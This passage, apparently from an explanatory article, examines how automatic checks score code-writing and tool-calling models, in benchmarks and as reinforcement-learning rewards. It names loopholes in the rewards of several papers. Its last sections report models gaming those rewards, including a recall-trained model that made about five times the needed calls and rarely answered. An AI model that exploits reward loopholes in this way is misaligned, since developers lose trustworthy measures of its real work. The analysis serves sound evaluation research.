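| Weighted score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Separate column: right calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Separate column: runs without an error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Separate column: right averages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The merged score doesn't show why each program passed. Readers who disagree with the API-only passes can't remove them, and readers can't tell when one model gets more of its score from them than another, as model X did in the audit example.

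B, C and D get the same weighted score, although C is the only one of the three with the right averages. An average of 0.625 could also come from very different sets of programs. The PETSc results show how much a combined score can hide. The benchmark combines five categories into a score out of 100, with 35% of the weight on correctness and 20% on PETSc's own conventions. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

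| Model | Average score | Passed all gates | Average among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 12 of 18 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 9 of 18 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6 | 8 of 18 | 73.4 |

Claude and Gemini look equally good on the combined score, but Claude wrote more programs that ran, while Gemini's scored much higher when they ran. This is partly because Claude passed the gates on a hard problem where Gemini always failed them, and failed the gates on an easy problem that Gemini could solve. Zhang and colleagues publish both the combined score and the category scores, and say the first shouldn't replace the second.

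Partial credit for being numerically close has a similar weakness. For single numbers, T2J-Bench measures similarity as

1 − 2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

This formula would give candidate B 0.71 for reporting North's average as 20 instead of 15. B's correct average for South would earn 1, so its overall score would be 0.86. This much partial credit is reasonable when comparing two machine-learning libraries, whose results always differ slightly, but generous for a program that dropped a row of data.

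Separate columns avoid most of these problems. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained small models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, and compared them with an earlier system called CheMatAgent. They reported the calls, the values that the calls returned and the final answers separately. For calls and values they used F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's calls that are right) with recall (the share of the reference calls that the model makes). These are the results on 200 questions for two systems built on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B:

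| System | Right tools (F1) | Right returned values (F1) | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheMatAgent, version M3 | 92.5% | 85.4% | 72.2% |
| Dariani and colleagues' model | 95.9% | 89.7% | 64.0% |

The new model was better than CheMatAgent at calling tools but worse at answering the questions. A simple average of the three columns would not show either difference, since it would be 83.4% for CheMatAgent and 83.2% for the new model. An LLM judged the final answers, so some of those verdicts may be wrong.

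Separate columns can still leave the overlap between results unclear. In the sales example, 75% of the programs make the right calls and 50% find the right averages. Given only those totals, the share that do both could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. It is 25%, because only A does both. Publishing the verdicts for each program shows the overlap and lets readers apply their own rule. The output column is the safest choice for a headline figure because it is closest to what most people think a coding score means.

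### Using the check to train a model

Many developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program assigns each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. False credit during training therefore leads the model to write more programs of the kind that received it, whereas in a benchmark it only makes one evaluation inaccurate.

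A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result makes an answer more likely and a negative result makes it less likely. If a model wrote candidates A to D for the sales task, the results would be:

| Source of the reward | A | B | C | D |
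|---|---|---|---|---|
| API check | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Correct verdicts | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Training with the API check as the reward would encourage the empty dictionary as much as the correct table, and would strongly discourage C, which finds the right averages. The rate of false credit measured before training would no longer apply, because the model's mistakes would shift towards those the check can't detect.

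### Rewards for similar syntax trees

Researchers first used syntax trees in rewards to measure the similarity of whole programs. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method called PPOCoder. Its reward for a finished program is

R = R_cs + R_ast + R_dfg − β · R_kl

R_cs is 1 if the program passes every test, −0.3 if it fails a test, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it doesn't compile. R_ast and R_dfg measure overlap with the reference's syntax tree and data flow on a scale from 0 to 1, as Match_ast and Match_df do in CodeBLEU. R_kl is a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and β sets its size.

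Before that penalty, a program that fails the tests but is almost identical to the reference can earn nearly −0.3 + 1 + 1 = 1.7. A correct program earns less than that if it shares under 35% of the reference's structure on average. In the sales example, a program that replaces `mean` with `sum` could therefore earn more than candidate C, which uses a loop, even if the tests accepted C's dictionary.

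One task, completing Python functions, had no tests, so R_cs showed only whether the code compiled. Training raised the share that compiled from 52.1% to 97.7%, but the share that matched the original text stayed at 42.6%. Text matching misses correct alternatives, so some of the extra programs that compiled may have been correct, but these results don't show that they were. On a set of programming problems where the reward included tests, pass@1 rose only from 1.30% to 1.74%. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not improve measures that the reward doesn't target.

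*Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) based its reward on tree similarity alone, apart from a penalty for code that doesn't parse. Verilog is a language for designing circuits. The comparison ignores variable names and constants, so a circuit that counts to 8 instead of 16 could get the full reward.

### Rewards for matching tool calls

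Later work compares the calls themselves. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models to reply to requests with calls to tools. Their reward adds three scores:

- r_name is the number of tool names that the model's calls and the reference calls share, divided by the number of different names in the two sets together.
- r_param does the same for the parameter names in each reference call and its closest match, and adds up the results.
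- r_value is the number of parameters whose values exactly match the reference.

The total is then scaled to run from −3 to 3:

R_correct = 6 · (r_name + r_param + r_value) / S_max − 3

S_max is the highest possible total, which is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of their parameters. A reply in the right format earns one more point. For the die example from BFCL, S_max is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the formula gives these rewards:

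| Reply | r_name | r_param | r_value | R_correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| `n=20, k=5` | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Two calls, one with `p=0.6` and one with `p=60` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The second reply gets most of the reward even though a probability of 60 is impossible. The last row shows a loophole in the formula, which compares tool names as sets and counts only the best match for each reference call. A model can therefore try several values in separate calls to the same tool without a penalty.

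The reward worked well in practice. The table shows scores before and after training on 4,000 examples. The first two score columns are for two different groups of BFCL tasks, one graded by AST and the other by running the calls. The last column is the share of correct answers on Bamboogle, a set of questions that the models could research with a search tool.

| Model | BFCL, graded by AST | BFCL, graded by running | Bamboogle answers |
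|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.0% → 78.0% | 13.2% → 77.0% | 20.8% → 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.5% → 81.6% | 40.8% → 79.4% | 52.0% → 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% → 86.2% | 70.1% → 78.3% | 69.6% → 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.4% → 74.4% | 14.6% → 75.2% | 34.4% → 52.0% |

The models also improved on tasks graded on results, so they hadn't just learned to satisfy the formula. They showed no sign of using the loophole on Bamboogle, since none averaged more than 1.7 calls per question. But their answers improved much less than their calls did. For the 7B model, the AST score rose by 20 points and the share of right answers by only 2.4.

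Partial credit was useful in training, even though it makes a misleading score. When Qian and colleagues rewarded only complete matches, the 1.5B model's overall BFCL score was 36.7% instead of 46.2%, and the Llama model's was 36.0% instead of 44.1%. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and there are often none when a weak model must get everything right to earn any reward.

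But a higher reward didn't always mean a better model. Models that first learned from example solutions earned higher rewards in training than models that started without them, but did worse on the benchmarks.

Developers were still using the same formula in late 2026, for instance in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026). *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a stricter baseline that rewards a tool call only if the name and all the arguments exactly match the reference. One part of the reward in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is looser. It checks only the function's name and its parameter names, so a call with every value wrong can get full credit for that part. The reward also checks that the call runs, but `p=60` might pass that check too if the function doesn't reject impossible probabilities.

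### Evidence that models exploit these rewards

The clearest evidence comes from Dariani and colleagues, who compared several rewards on the chemistry questions. One was recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right tool and arguments. This reward didn't penalize extra calls or require the model to answer the question.

The trained model's recall was 98.25%, but its precision was only 19.70%, so it made about five times as many calls as the questions needed. In 97% of its attempts it never gave an answer. Candidate D likewise makes the right calls but returns nothing.

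Replacing recall with F1 fixed the problem, because F1 falls when a model makes unnecessary calls. The recall and precision above give an F1 of about 33%. But an F1 reward still doesn't check the answer, so a model that made exactly the right calls and then stopped would get the full reward. Dariani and colleagues also tested a reward based half on the tools and half on whether the returned values appear in the final answer. Candidate D would get at most half of that reward.

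Models can also exploit API-call grading in less obvious ways. In an example from *STAR* (2026), a model requests airport statistics it doesn't need, and the call can still get a perfect score because it is well formed and fits the user's question. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses "tool-call hacking" to mean reward hacking by research agents, in which they earn high rewards without doing what the designer intended.

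A developer may not notice such behaviour if the check used in training also evaluates the finished model. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses one scoring function for training and evaluation, and presents this as an advantage because the two then match exactly. Its reward subtracts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference, which closes the loophole in the ToolRL formula. But if a model found another loophole, its evaluation score would rise along with its reward. A separate test of the final answers would be much more likely to reveal the problem, as the chemistry results show.

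All of this evidence of exploitation comes from models that call tools one at a time. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a model to write whole data science programs with an API check as the only reward. The risk of exploitation is probably greater with whole programs, because they contain more code that the check doesn't cover.
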